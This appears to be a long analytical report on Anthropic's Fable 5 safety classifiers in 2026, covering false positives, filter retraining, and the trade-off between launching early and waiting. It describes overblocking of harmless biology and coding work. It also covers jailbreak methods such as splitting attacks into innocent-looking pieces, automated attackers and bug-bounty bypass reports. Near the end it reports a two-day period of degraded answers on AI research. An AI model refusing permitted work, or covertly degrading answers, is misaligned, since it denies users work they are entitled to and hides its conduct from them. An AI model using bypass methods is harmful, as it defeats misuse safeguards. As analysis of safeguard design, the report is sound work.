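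The clearest evidence that interventions made customers want other suppliers is a September remark to Axios by Joseph Perla, the founder of the routing company. His company handles requests for several suppliers, so it is well placed to see such changes. But it also makes money when customers want more than one supplier, and Perla gave no figures. His remark therefore shows that some customers were affected, but not that the effect was large.

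Companies also had alternatives of nearly the same quality. Ehrenberg (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, that Fable 5 led a test that judges both whether code works and how well it is designed. It scored 29.1% to Opus 4.8's 25.0%, but used far more tokens and cost more. When a solution only had to work, GPT-5.5 led by ten points. A programmer could reasonably decide that a small lead was not worth both the price and the interruptions.

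Figures from Vercel, a developer platform, show customers adding suppliers. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that open models, which anyone can download, processed more than half of the platform's text traffic in August, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Developers seem to be moving routine work to open models while still paying for Claude on harder tasks. Price alone could explain this, and the figures can't show whether false positives contributed.

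Early choices may also matter less than they seem to, because the market moves fast. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter. Customers who adopt each new model within months can't be very attached to their defaults, so a developer can win them back with its next release. But a model that is new for only a few months has little time to recover from a bad start. Fable 5 was Anthropic's newest Fable model for 84 days before version 5.1 replaced it, and it was offline for 19 of those days.

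Individual users may influence what their employers buy. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company's share-sale prospectus as saying that people who see Claude's value for themselves "become advocates within their organizations". If that is right, someone who got the weaker model after typing "hello!" is less likely to recommend Claude at work. The prospectus describes only the favourable case, which a company selling shares has reason to stress. Any loss would also appear months later, when companies did not sign contracts they otherwise would have.

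### Professionals in blocked fields

Biologists and security specialists had the most reason to leave, since the filter blocked so much of their ordinary work. If they left, Anthropic would lose their feedback as well as their subscriptions. Developers learn where a filter is wrong from blocked requests and from people who can explain why those requests were harmless. Without these specialists, a developer has fewer difficult cases to learn from.

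The fallback rate can even improve because users leave. Take the invented case in which biology made up 3% of sessions, 90% of those fell back, and the overall rate was 5%. If half of the biology sessions disappear and nothing else changes, the overall rate falls to about 3.7%:

(1.5 × 0.90 + 2.3) ÷ 98.5 ≈ 3.7%

A team that watched only this number might wrongly conclude that its filter had improved. To avoid this mistake, it could follow a fixed group of customers and count how many stop using the model, or ask some of those who stopped why they left.

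There is little direct evidence that professionals left in large numbers. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biological data, kept testing the models and found that Fable 5.1 avoided many of the reasoning errors that Opus 5 made. It also found that the safeguards still blocked many harmless questions. On most of its tests, the majority of refusals came after the model had started the analysis. In these cases, the model had typically run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens before the block, and in 40% of them it had opened a common type of file for single-cell data.

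A refusal at that point is worse for the user than an immediate one because it wastes the work already done. LatchBio still advised its readers to turn on a fallback model rather than avoid Fable. A company that publishes tests of a model is probably more committed than a student who tries it once, so its patience is weak evidence about people who left quietly. But its response does show that a frustrated professional can remain a good source of feedback, particularly if the model is clearly better when it answers.

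### Pressure to loosen the filter

Most complaints to the developer are about false stops rather than missed attacks. In the earlier example with 10 million requests, the filter made about 10,000 false stops and missed one attack. If one in a hundred people complained about a false stop, the developer would receive 100 complaints. The attacker would not report the miss, and the victim might never learn that an AI model had helped the attacker. A developer that adjusted its filter in response to complaints would therefore loosen it even when the threshold rule requires it to stay strict.

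Competition adds to the pressure. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions and charge by use instead. The programmer Simon Willison argues in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026) that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made this plan untenable. From 20 July Anthropic included the model in its more expensive plans. This concession on price and capacity did not weaken any safeguard, but a company that gives way on one complaint because of a rival may be tempted to give way on another. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could delay releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models.

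Fable 5 is a poor example of a developer loosening a filter too soon. Users were angriest in June, but the next change to the cybersecurity filter made it stricter, and Anthropic narrowed the biology filter only in August. However, the US government had pushed hard in the opposite direction from users, and few developers will face an export order in the first week of a release. User anger could plausibly lead a developer to loosen a filter too soon, but this case cannot show how strong that pressure would be without a government opposing it.

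### GPT-5's launch in August 2025

A launch can go badly in a similar way even when the safety filters aren't the problem. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it also introduced an automatic switch that chose between a fast model and one that reasoned for longer. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the switch had been broken for part of the first day, which had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

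Many users were also angry that OpenAI had removed older models from ChatGPT without warning, especially GPT-4o, whose manner they preferred. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days and raised their usage limits.

The broken switch is good evidence that poor routing can damage a model's reputation, since Altman said it had made the model look worse than it was. It is weaker evidence of lasting harm, since OpenAI reported that weekly ChatGPT users rose from about 700 million that August to 800 million in October, though that growth could hide many disappointed customers.

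OpenAI's problem was also easier to repair, because it could fix the switch and bring back an old model without making anything more dangerous. Anthropic could not quickly remove most of Fable 5's false positives, because the same filter was stopping the harmful requests, so users kept running into them for months. GPT-5 shows that a fast repair may be enough to survive a bad start, but that is less reassuring to a developer whose repair takes a summer.

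### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's revenue grew, whereas one might expect it to suffer if false positives had driven customers away on a large scale. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the company's revenue run rate, the usual measure, which scales the revenue of a recent short period up to a year, at over $47 billion in late May. By the end of July it was about $65 billion, which is consistent with Morningstar's calculation that a $2 trillion valuation would be about 31 times July's annualised revenue.

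The company had told investors to expect more than $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. It passed that figure comfortably despite the complaints and the shutdown. This is strong evidence that Fable 5's first weeks did not seriously damage the company as a whole.

Growth slowed after May. Futurum Group's figures show the run rate rising from $19 billion in March to $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May, or nearly 60% a month. It then rose 38% from May to July, or about 18% a month. Third-quarter revenue suggests that growth was also slow after July. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives revenue of $16.96 billion for the quarter, an average of $5.65 billion a month, which is only slightly more than the $5.4 billion a month implied by July's run rate of $65 billion. The comparison is rough, because a company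 can define its run rate differently from the revenue in its accounts.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% over the whole quarter, down from 144% in the quarter before, according to Shetti and Basil in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also returned to an operating loss.

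Other factors could explain this slowdown, so it should not be blamed on the filters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi offers several explanations, including Fable's data retention rule, users' dislike of recent Opus models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra and a possible summer lull, but does not list false positives. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* cites renewed competition from OpenAI. Prices were also falling. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut its prices to a fifth of their previous level in July and that Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20% in September. After its revenue more than doubled in one quarter, Anthropic was also unlikely to sustain that growth rate.

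Total revenue also doesn't show whether customers have moved between Anthropic's own models. In July the company released Opus 5, which *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article in The Batch, describes as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. If a customer gave up on Fable 5 and moved to Opus 5, their spending still counts as Anthropic revenue. So does a customer's spending on blocked requests that go to Opus 4.8, although that model costs half as much per token as Fable 5.

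Even a large effect on Fable 5's sales could be too small to see in Anthropic's total revenue. Suppose the model brought in 10% of third-quarter revenue, and a better launch would have raised its sales by 25%. Anthropic's revenue would have been about $420 million higher, and would have grown by 50% instead of 47%. Nobody outside the company could have detected the difference. A few large customers can also move the total by more than that. Two of them account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic.

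Limited computing capacity makes total revenue even harder to interpret. Anthropic was rationing Fable 5 in July, so when one customer left, another who had been waiting could use the freed capacity. Revenue might stay the same while the company lost the biologists and security specialists it had hoped to attract.

Financial Express also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. That makes a mass departure unlikely, but it doesn't show whether customers would have spent more without the interruptions. A customer whose spending rose from $1 million to $9 million, for example, might otherwise have spent $12 million.

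Anthropic could estimate the effect from its own records by comparing spending by customers in fields the filter often blocked, such as biology, with spending by similar customers in fields it rarely blocked, such as law. If spending in both groups had grown at the same pace before the 9 June launch and then slowed only among the biologists, the filter would be the likely cause. The August update would provide a second test, because the biologists' spending should have picked up as they had fewer fallbacks.

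## Correcting a filter after launch

Anthropic replaced its biology filter 58 days after launching it with Fable 5. The help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* dates the change to 6 August 2026 for Anthropic's own apps and developer platform. Customers who bought the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got the new filter later. For a while, a hospital that retested Fable 5 could have got results from either the old filter or the new one, depending on where it bought access.

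The complaints had continued. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* (2026) reports that harmless requests kept triggering the safeguards while Anthropic tuned them, and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

### How Anthropic replaced the biology filter

In the Boston study, the original filter blocked questions including "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" To let such questions through, a developer first has to find out that the filter blocks them, which it can learn from user reports, published tests and stored traffic. User reports are good for discovering a type of mistake but poor for estimating how common it is, because most people don't report a block. An attacker can also report a correct block as a mistake, so staff have to check each report against the policy before acting on it.

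Next, the developer revises the written list of allowed and forbidden content that the classifier learns from. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting its biology list and described the harmless uses in detail. In an invented example, a rule against explaining how diseases kill could get an exception for questions about a patient's chances of survival. The exception has to be narrow, or someone planning an attack could ask which infections people are least likely to survive.

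Anthropic then asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. A doctor can say which questions patients ask every day, and a weapons specialist can notice when an exception reveals too much.

After that, the company produced new training data from the revised list and retrained the classifier. Retraining can change decisions that nobody meant to change, because the classifier learns from examples and does not look up the rules. A new version may allow the question about ovarian cancer but block one about diabetes that the old version allowed. Testers therefore need to replay requests that the old filter allowed as well as those it blocked.

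Before release, Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, but "generally" doesn't specify how often it could miss them. If the test contained 300 harmful requests, a filter that misses 1% would miss about three, and one that misses 2% would miss about six. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, even though the second filter would let through twice as many attacks.

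In Anthropic's testing, the new filter reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products. Fable 5 could now answer more everyday questions and give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. If the update had the same effect on the 500 health questions in the Boston study, the filter would stop about 40 of them instead of 264. The questions come from a public collection, so anyone could repeat the test.

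Anthropic kept the blocks on virology, toxicology and molecular design, along with a safety margin, and said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

### What an 85% reduction can mean

The main text of Anthropic's announcement does not describe the test requests, give their number, or compare how many harmful requests the two filters missed. The sample size is probably the least serious of these omissions, because Anthropic had plenty of blocked requests and could easily have used a large sample. If testers replayed only 100 requests that the old filter had stopped and the new one stopped 15, the true reduction could plausibly lie between 77% and 91%. With 10,000 requests and the same proportion stopped, the range would be about 84% to 86%.

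The mix of requests behind the 85% figure matters more, and Anthropic has described it in two ways. In August the figure referred to all biology-related fallbacks. In September Anthropic wrote that the filter fired 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5*, an Italian news report on the August update, had also described the figure as a reduction in blocked harmless queries.

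These descriptions can imply quite different results. Suppose the old filter blocked 900 everyday questions and 100 research questions, and the new one still blocks all the research questions. If total fallbacks fell by 85%, 150 would remain, and only 50 of them would be everyday questions. If only fallbacks on everyday questions fell by 85%, 135 everyday questions would still be blocked, and total fallbacks would have fallen by 76.5%. Patients and students would then meet nearly three times as many blocks as in the first case.

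A drop in fallbacks also doesn't show that the filter has become more precise, because a developer can get the same drop by raising the threshold. The following example compares an old filter with two possible replacements on 10,000 biology requests, 20 of them harmful.

| Filter | Requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
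| Old filter | 2,000 | 1,980 | 20 | 0 |
| Retrained, more precise filter | 300 | 280 | 20 | 0 |
| Old filter with a higher threshold | 300 | 288 | 12 | 8 |

The retrained filter and the old filter with a higher threshold both reduce fallbacks by 85%, and ordinary users could hardly tell them apart. Only a test on harmful requests would show that the retrained filter still catches every attack, while the old one lets eight through.

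Anthropic retrained its classifier rather than just raising the threshold. But a retrained classifier also needs a new threshold, and some of the improvement could come from choosing a more lenient one. Anthropic's diagram of the update shows requests running from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with the blocking boundary moving towards the harmful end, which would fit either a more precise filter or a more lenient one. Anthropic attributes the change to better discrimination between harmless and dual-use questions. That is plausible after weeks of work on the rules, but others can't check it unless Anthropic publishes miss rates.

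*fable5 classifier fpr*, a small group's outside test from the launch week, publishes 120 exam questions, the outcome of each on Fable 5, and the results of a comparison run on Opus 4.8. Anyone could put the same questions to the updated model and see which decisions had changed. This would not measure missed attacks, because the exam questions are harmless. Developers could fill that gap by publishing the number of harmful test cases they used and the share that each version of the filter caught, without revealing the cases themselves.

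### The September and November updates

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with a revised cybersecurity filter. In the introduction to its announcement, the company says the new safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, but it later says Claude Code users can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session on average. These claims differ because an intervention can be correct.

Part of the reduction came from a change of policy. Anthropic now allows Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities, which it had previously restricted. For example, if Claude Code users used to see 100 interventions, 40 of them for such searches, allowing the searches would leave 60. If a more accurate classifier then cut those 60 to 40, total interventions would have fallen by 60%, but interventions on work the filter still covers would have fallen by only a third. Anthropic gives no breakdown,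 so the actual improvement in accuracy could be larger or smaller than in this example.

The policy change makes sense because programmers who want to repair their own software normally have its source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled program, the version that a computer runs. Anthropic explains in the model's system card that it still blocks searches of compiled programs because attackers use such searches more. The distinction is less useful for open-source software, whose source code is available to everyone.

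Anthropic measures the 60% reduction against the previous safeguards on Fable 5, presumably the stricter filter it introduced in July, so the reduction since launch may be smaller. For example, if the July filter had raised interventions from 100 to 150, a 60% cut would bring them down to 60, which is only 40% below the level at launch.

Anthropic published much more about missed attacks for this update than for the one in August. It tested the new filter against an automated attacker and found the filter about as robust as Fable 5's. Anthropic had added seven tasks to the test and removed two, but it reran Fable 5 on the revised test, so the comparison is fair. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, used its own automated attacker to ask 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information from only two, both dual-use. These results are good evidence that narrowing the filter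 did not make it much easier to bypass.

Anthropic also tested the filter on real requests that asked the model to find vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the defensive requests than Fable 5, and about as many as Opus 5. The text of the card doesn't give the number of requests. Anthropic picked them with the probes it uses for monitoring, so the sample would leave out any attack those probes didn't detect. The filter's first stage is also a probe, and if it misses similar attacks, the test would make the filter look better than it is.

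A low block rate on defensive work needs to be read alongside how often the filter misses requests it should block. Claude Sonnet 5, a less powerful comparison model with its own filters, blocked less defensive coding work than Fable 5.1, but its filters also missed some of the searches of compiled programs that Anthropic wanted to stop. That trade-off may be acceptable for a weaker model, which gives an attacker less help, but it would be a bad one for Fable.

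The November figure is harder to assess. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports about 55% fewer unnecessary blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, but does not describe the testers or their requests. Goel writes in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that the company considers the cybersecurity and biology safeguards as robust as before, and that Fable 5.2 still blocks most cybersecurity tasks.

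The September figure, a 60% reduction, covers cybersecurity interventions in one product, while the November figure, a 55% reduction, covers unnecessary blocks in early testing. Multiplying them to conclude that only 18% of interventions remain (0.40 × 0.45) would make sense only if both counted the same kind of stop on similar work.

### Customer data and user reports

To repair a filter, a developer needs examples of its mistakes. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists reducing false positives among Anthropic's stated reasons for keeping customers' data for 30 days. With stored requests, the developer can test a new filter on the ones the old filter misjudged before releasing it.

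Repairing a filter can take longer than the 30 days for which requests are normally kept. Anthropic replaced the biology filter almost two months after launch, by which time most requests from the first week would have passed that limit. Forrester mentions that Anthropic keeps some data longer under certain conditions. When those conditions don't apply, the developer has to label useful examples quickly or work with more recent traffic, and by then some frustrated biologists may have stopped using the model.

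Many business customers disliked the rule. ML6, a consultancy, called it a potential blocker and the most significant operational change with Mythos-class models. A bank or hospital may have promised its clients that no outside company will store their information. The ARC Prize Foundation had declined to run its verified evaluation for a similar reason.

Forrester is also concerned about government access. The retention period is the same length as the period in the White House's voluntary framework for sharing models before release, and Forrester argues that safety monitoring and potential government visibility are now adjacent ideas. The matching lengths are weak evidence of a connection, because the framework covers access to models, not to customers' conversations. A cautious company might still prefer that Anthropic not keep its conversations, since Anthropic could then not hand them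 over to the government.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as Anthropic's answer to this pushback. Anthropic announced the system in September, after developing it with more than 100 customers in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. Conversations stay in the customer's own cloud, and by default the customer's staff read any that need human review. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without any data retention. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the system entered public beta in November.

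This arrangement helps more with monitoring than with correcting false positives. If Anthropic's staff can't read a hospital's blocked requests, they depend on the hospital to recognise a mistake and send an example. If the hospital doesn't, Anthropic loses some of its most useful test cases. One solution would be to run a new filter in shadow mode inside the customer's cloud. The customer's staff could review the requests it flagged and send Anthropic only the number of mistakes in each category.

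Users of the chat applications can report a mistaken block with the "Send feedback" option, and Anthropic says these reports help it narrow the safeguards. Anthropic also set up an email address for comments on its cybersecurity safeguards. A useful report includes any files and stored memory as well as the last message. If a user reports that Fable 5 blocked "hello!", the developer can't reproduce the mistake from that word alone.

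### How new bypass reports widen the filter

Users report harmless requests that the filter blocks. Security researchers also look for ways to get harmful requests past it, and Anthropic invites them to submit possible bypasses of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. Each confirmed bypass gives the company a reason to block more requests.

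The way Anthropic trains its cybersecurity classifiers helps explain how this can produce new false positives. The company starts with harmful exchanges, adds variations that imitate the bypasses it worries about most, and then adds attacks invented by automated attackers. It gives extra weight to long agent tasks, since these make large-scale abuse possible. Many such attacks imitate ordinary programming, so the classifier may learn to treat a long debugging session as suspicious unless the developer adds enough harmless work of the same kind to the training data.

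Widening a filter can also be much faster than narrowing it. Anthropic put a stricter cybersecurity filter in place less than three weeks after the government's order of 12 June, whereas repairing the biology filter took about two months. The order made the cybersecurity work more urgent, but that work was probably also easier. To block a known technique, a developer needs examples of it, but before allowing a new group of harmless requests, the developer has to check that attackers can't disguise harmful requests as part of that group.

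Some reports should not lead to a wider filter. For example, Trajectory Labs split attacks into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic expected less capable models to produce comparable results without Fable's help, so blocking the pieces would have interrupted ordinary work and gained little.

For other reports, the developer can apply the threshold rule's reasoning to the proposed change. A stricter filter that would block five more attacks and 50,000 more harmless requests a month is worth adopting only if one attack does more harm than blocking 10,000 harmless requests.

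Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale could help with this decision, although the company proposed it mainly to give developers and governments consistent terms for discussing bypasses. Reviewers add up a bypass's scores on four criteria to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). A CJS-0 bypass adds nothing to attackers' existing tools, which would normally be a reason to leave the filter alone. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were five times as serious, and a CJS-1 bypass justified 100 extra false positives for every attack prevented, a CJS-4 bypass would justify 12,500 (100 × 5³). Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for instance when a bypass will take a long time to fix, but they may not lower it. A developer that used the scale this way would therefore tend to accept too many false positives when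 the formula overstated a bypass's severity.

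## Launching with a broad filter or waiting for a precise one

A developer may finish a model before it has a filter that can reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The developer can then launch the model with a filter that also blocks many harmless requests, or hold the model back while it improves the filter. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a broad biology filter in June 2026. In November it announced that it was holding back stronger models until their filters improved.

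### The case for launching

The best argument for launching with a broad filter is that most people gain from it and hardly anyone loses capability. Lawyers don't need a more precise biology filter, so waiting for one would only have delayed their access to the better model, by weeks or months according to Anthropic's estimate. Biologists whose questions fall back to an Opus model get roughly what they would have had during the wait.

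The wait could also have been much longer than that estimate. Anthropic needed about eight weeks to build a biology filter that let through far more everyday health questions, but in November Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research. If the company had waited for a filter that suited professional biologists, the general public would still have had no Mythos-class model five months later.

Another argument for launching with a broad filter is that real use exposes mistakes that tests miss. Few testers would have thought to check whether "hello!" triggers a biology filter. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios in June that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fewer harmless requests to fall back as testing continued. But a developer can find many of these mistakes in shadow mode or with a small group of early customers, before the public pays for the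 model. A public launch mainly adds attackers and uses that nobody predicted.

Developers also launch early because of competition. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote in November that even a six-week delay is very substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had already delayed one public release. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) says the company had its first Mythos-class models in February but kept them from the general public until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. Amodei thought the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

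### The case for waiting

An unfinished filter burdens users while the developer improves it. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models, so a biologist who bought it for research paid for a capability that the filter mostly withheld. Customers also did some of the testing. They lost time to each mistaken block, and more if they reported it.

A broad filter can also shut out a whole profession, in this case biologists, whom Anthropic particularly wanted to help. The company believes AI can do the most good in biology and medicine. Constantin reports that Amodei acknowledged in October that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's safeguards are and that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point. Amodei was defending Anthropic's record to a critic by listing safety decisions that had cost it money, so he had a reason to stress the commercial damage.

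A model's behavior at launch can also affect its reputation later. In late November Anthropic had to deny that it trained Claude to sabotage users' work, according to the Vietnamese report *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* (Soha). Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who also had a contract with Anthropic, had claimed that Claude undermined AI research at every stage, and he built a tool called DoNotSabotage to keep his work away from it. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research when it runs the model, but admitted that it had done so for the first two days after Fable 5's launch. He said some of the criticism relied on outdated documents about that model.

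Anthropic was therefore still answering for the hidden safeguard more than five months later, though the policy had lasted only two days. The company could have dropped it without delaying the launch. Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, said that Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the frontier of AI, but he cited the current limits on AI research in Fable 5.2 rather than the events of June. Apart from Joseph Perla's remark to Axios, there is little evidence that mistaken blocks on biology or coding requests caused similar lasting resentment.

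### The view that filters are too weak

Both arguments assume that general release is acceptable if the filter is good enough. The officials who reportedly wanted safeguards nobody could bypass came close to rejecting that assumption in June, because no known filter meets their standard.

Amodei holds a narrower version of this view. He defends the release of Fable 5, but wrote in November that Anthropic's filters were not yet good enough for more capable models, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). He thinks the filters should be improved before such models are released, but doesn't favor withholding the models permanently.

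The case for the stricter view is that attackers can try as often as they like, split a task into innocent-looking pieces, and cause irreversible damage. But adopting it would also mean withholding models whose remaining risk is small. The blogger thezvi, who calls Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate", still accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, though he worries more about the systems that come next.

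### A simple comparison

A short calculation can show what the choice depends on. Suppose a developer can launch now with a broad filter or wait T weeks for a precise one. Let V be the weekly gain to users from having the new model instead of the older one, and q the share of use that the broad filter blocks. Let R be the lasting loss of trust from a bad start, and H the added expected harm from misuse if the developer launches now. Launching is better if:

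(1 − q) × V × T > R + H

With V = 100, q = 5% and T = 8, the left side is:

0.95 × 100 × 8 = 760

The units are arbitrary, but 760 equals 7.6 weeks of the model's full benefit. Launching is better unless the lost trust and added harm together outweigh that benefit.

The overall share of blocked use has little effect. If the filter blocked 10% instead of 5%, the left side would fall only to 720, whereas halving the wait to four weeks would cut it to 380. An eight-week wait is realistic for Fable 5, since Anthropic announced the new biology filter on 7 August, 59 days after the launch. But the model was offline for 19 of those days, so it was in use for about 5.7 weeks, which gives a left side of about 540.

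The formula gives a blocked request a value of zero because the user falls back to the older model, which they would also be using while waiting. Compared with waiting, users lose time to the disruption, money if they paid for the better model, and perhaps trust in the developer. Suppose the disruption from each blocked piece of work does as much harm as a successful piece does good. The left side then falls from 760 to (0.95 − 0.05) × 100 × 8 = 720. Disruption alone is therefore unlikely to make waiting the better choice for users as a whole, but a lasting loss of trust could.

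V also differs between users. Anthropic recommended Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work even after it released Fable 5.2, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026). Most of Fable's advantage presumably goes to people doing difficult technical work, who are also more likely to trigger the filters. If the blocked 5% of use accounts for 30% of the value, the left side falls from 760 to 560.

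V also depends on competition. If a rival releases an equally good model during the wait, users lose little from the delay because they can switch, but the developer loses its lead. The developer can therefore have a much stronger interest in launching early than the public does.

### Fields that the filter blocks almost entirely

The answer changes when the same calculation covers only one field. The table uses invented blocking rates and keeps V at 100 and T at 8.

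| Field | Share blocked (q) | Gain from launching now |
|---|---|---|
| All use | 5% | 760 |
| Law | 2.4% | 781 |
| Biology | 90% | 80 |
| Virology research | 99% | 8 |

An early launch brings virologists almost no benefit, so even a slight loss of trust outweighs it. But waiting would only spare them eight weeks of frustration at paying for a model they can hardly use, and lawyers would lose nearly all of their gain from the early launch.

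A developer can protect the virologists more easily by publishing the fallback rate for their field before they pay, which lowers R without delaying anyone. Trusted access can then lower q for the researchers who pass vetting. Trusted access works best if applications open on launch day, but most biologists could not apply on launch day in June.

The new model may be worth far more to a virologist than to a lawyer, perhaps because it could speed up work on a vaccine. This is a reason to improve the biology filter and the vetting programme quickly, but not to keep the model from lawyers in the meantime. It would be a reason to wait only if the launch delayed those improvements, for instance because the same engineers had to deal with complaints.

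### Expected harm from misuse

H can outweigh every other term because it is a small probability multiplied by a potentially enormous loss. Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* quotes Amodei as writing that AI-driven terrorism could kill millions through the misuse of biology.

Suppose that each unit in the comparison is worth $1 million, so that launching eight weeks early brings a benefit of $760 million. If an attack killed one million people and each life counted as $10 million, the loss would be $10 trillion. The probability at which the expected harm equals the whole benefit is:

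$760 million ÷ $10 trillion = 0.0076%

That is about 1 in 13,000. If launching early raised the chance of such an attack by more than this, waiting would be better even if nobody lost trust in the company.

Nobody can measure a probability that small. If one expert estimated it at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10 million, H would be 10,000 units by the first estimate and 1 unit by the second. The first expert should then oppose the launch and the second should support it, for any plausible values of q and R.

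This also explains why a broad filter can be the right choice for an early launch. Suppose a narrow filter blocks 1% of use and leaves H at 500, while a broad one blocks 5% and leaves H at 100. Before subtracting any loss of trust, the net gain is 792 − 500 = 292 with the narrow filter and 760 − 100 = 660 with the broad one. The extra blocking reduces the benefit to users by 32 units but prevents 400 units of expected harm.

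H includes only the harm that the launch adds, so it shrinks when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Constantin notes that Anthropic said in October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The added harm from releasing a model with Mythos's cyber skills may therefore have shrunk since June. The comparison covered only exploits, so it is not evidence about biology.

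Most of H falls on people outside the company, which gives a developer another reason to launch too early. In his November essay, Amodei argues that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Liability would make a developer bear more of H, but no company could pay the damages from an attack that killed a million people.

### The pause of November 2026

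In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He repeated that argument on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he still considered stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable".

In the new essay he disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches. Johnson quotes his reason, that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause is to last until Anthropic can improve them.

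Many reports confused this pause with a separate delay in training. Johnson's article attaches the six-week figure to the release, and the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also mentions a release, although her article mostly describes the training delay. Scripps News keeps the two apart. Anthropic in fact took several steps, with different reasons:

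| Step | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on general release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers not good enough for more capable models | Until the classifiers improve |
| Limits on internal use of one frontier model | Further testing, stronger monitoring and controls | While that work continued |
| Later start to the next model's pretraining, the first stage of training | Better protection of the weights and better alignment (getting the model to act on human intentions and values) | At least six weeks, from November to January |
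| Wait before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable | A first step towards limiting AI that builds its own successors | 14 days for each model |

Only the first step is about filters. It also differs from OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which concerned the model's own conduct.

Amodei's sentence doesn't make clear whether the classifiers missed too many attacks or stopped too many harmless requests, but the first is much more likely. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* describes the safeguards as not strong enough to prevent potential misuse. Anthropic's record also suggests that it delays a release when a filter misses too many attacks, but not when the filter only blocks too many harmless requests. It held the Mythos class back from February to June because the filters missed too much, and in June it launched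 Fable 5 with a biology filter that it knew would stop many harmless requests.

Anthropic could in theory have launched the stronger models behind even broader filters, but a wider safety margin does not stop every kind of bypass. To stop attacks split into ordinary tasks, the filters would have to block so much programming that q would rise sharply for the customers with the most use for the models.

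### How the pause fits with Fable 5.2

Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 to the general public three weeks earlier, on 9 November. Amodei said only that the pause was recent, so it may have begun after that release.

A better explanation is that the standard rises with the model's capability. Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, found 14.4% more known vulnerabilities than Mythos 5.1 and 10.2% more than Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's internal test. But on the company's other evaluations, Mythos 5.2's cyber skill was roughly on par with that of Opus 5.5, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Opus 5.5 had been on sale since September, so Fable 5.2 probably added little risk that the existing filters had not been built to handle. The models on hold are presumably a larger step in capability.

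Under the comparison formula, a filter can be good enough for one model but not for the next. Suppose that for Fable 5.2 the left side is 760, R is 100 and H is 200, so launching is clearly better. A stronger model might double the weekly gain, raising the left side to 1,520. If it also made each missed attack ten times as harmful, H would rise to 2,000, and waiting would be better even though the filter caught the same share of attacks.

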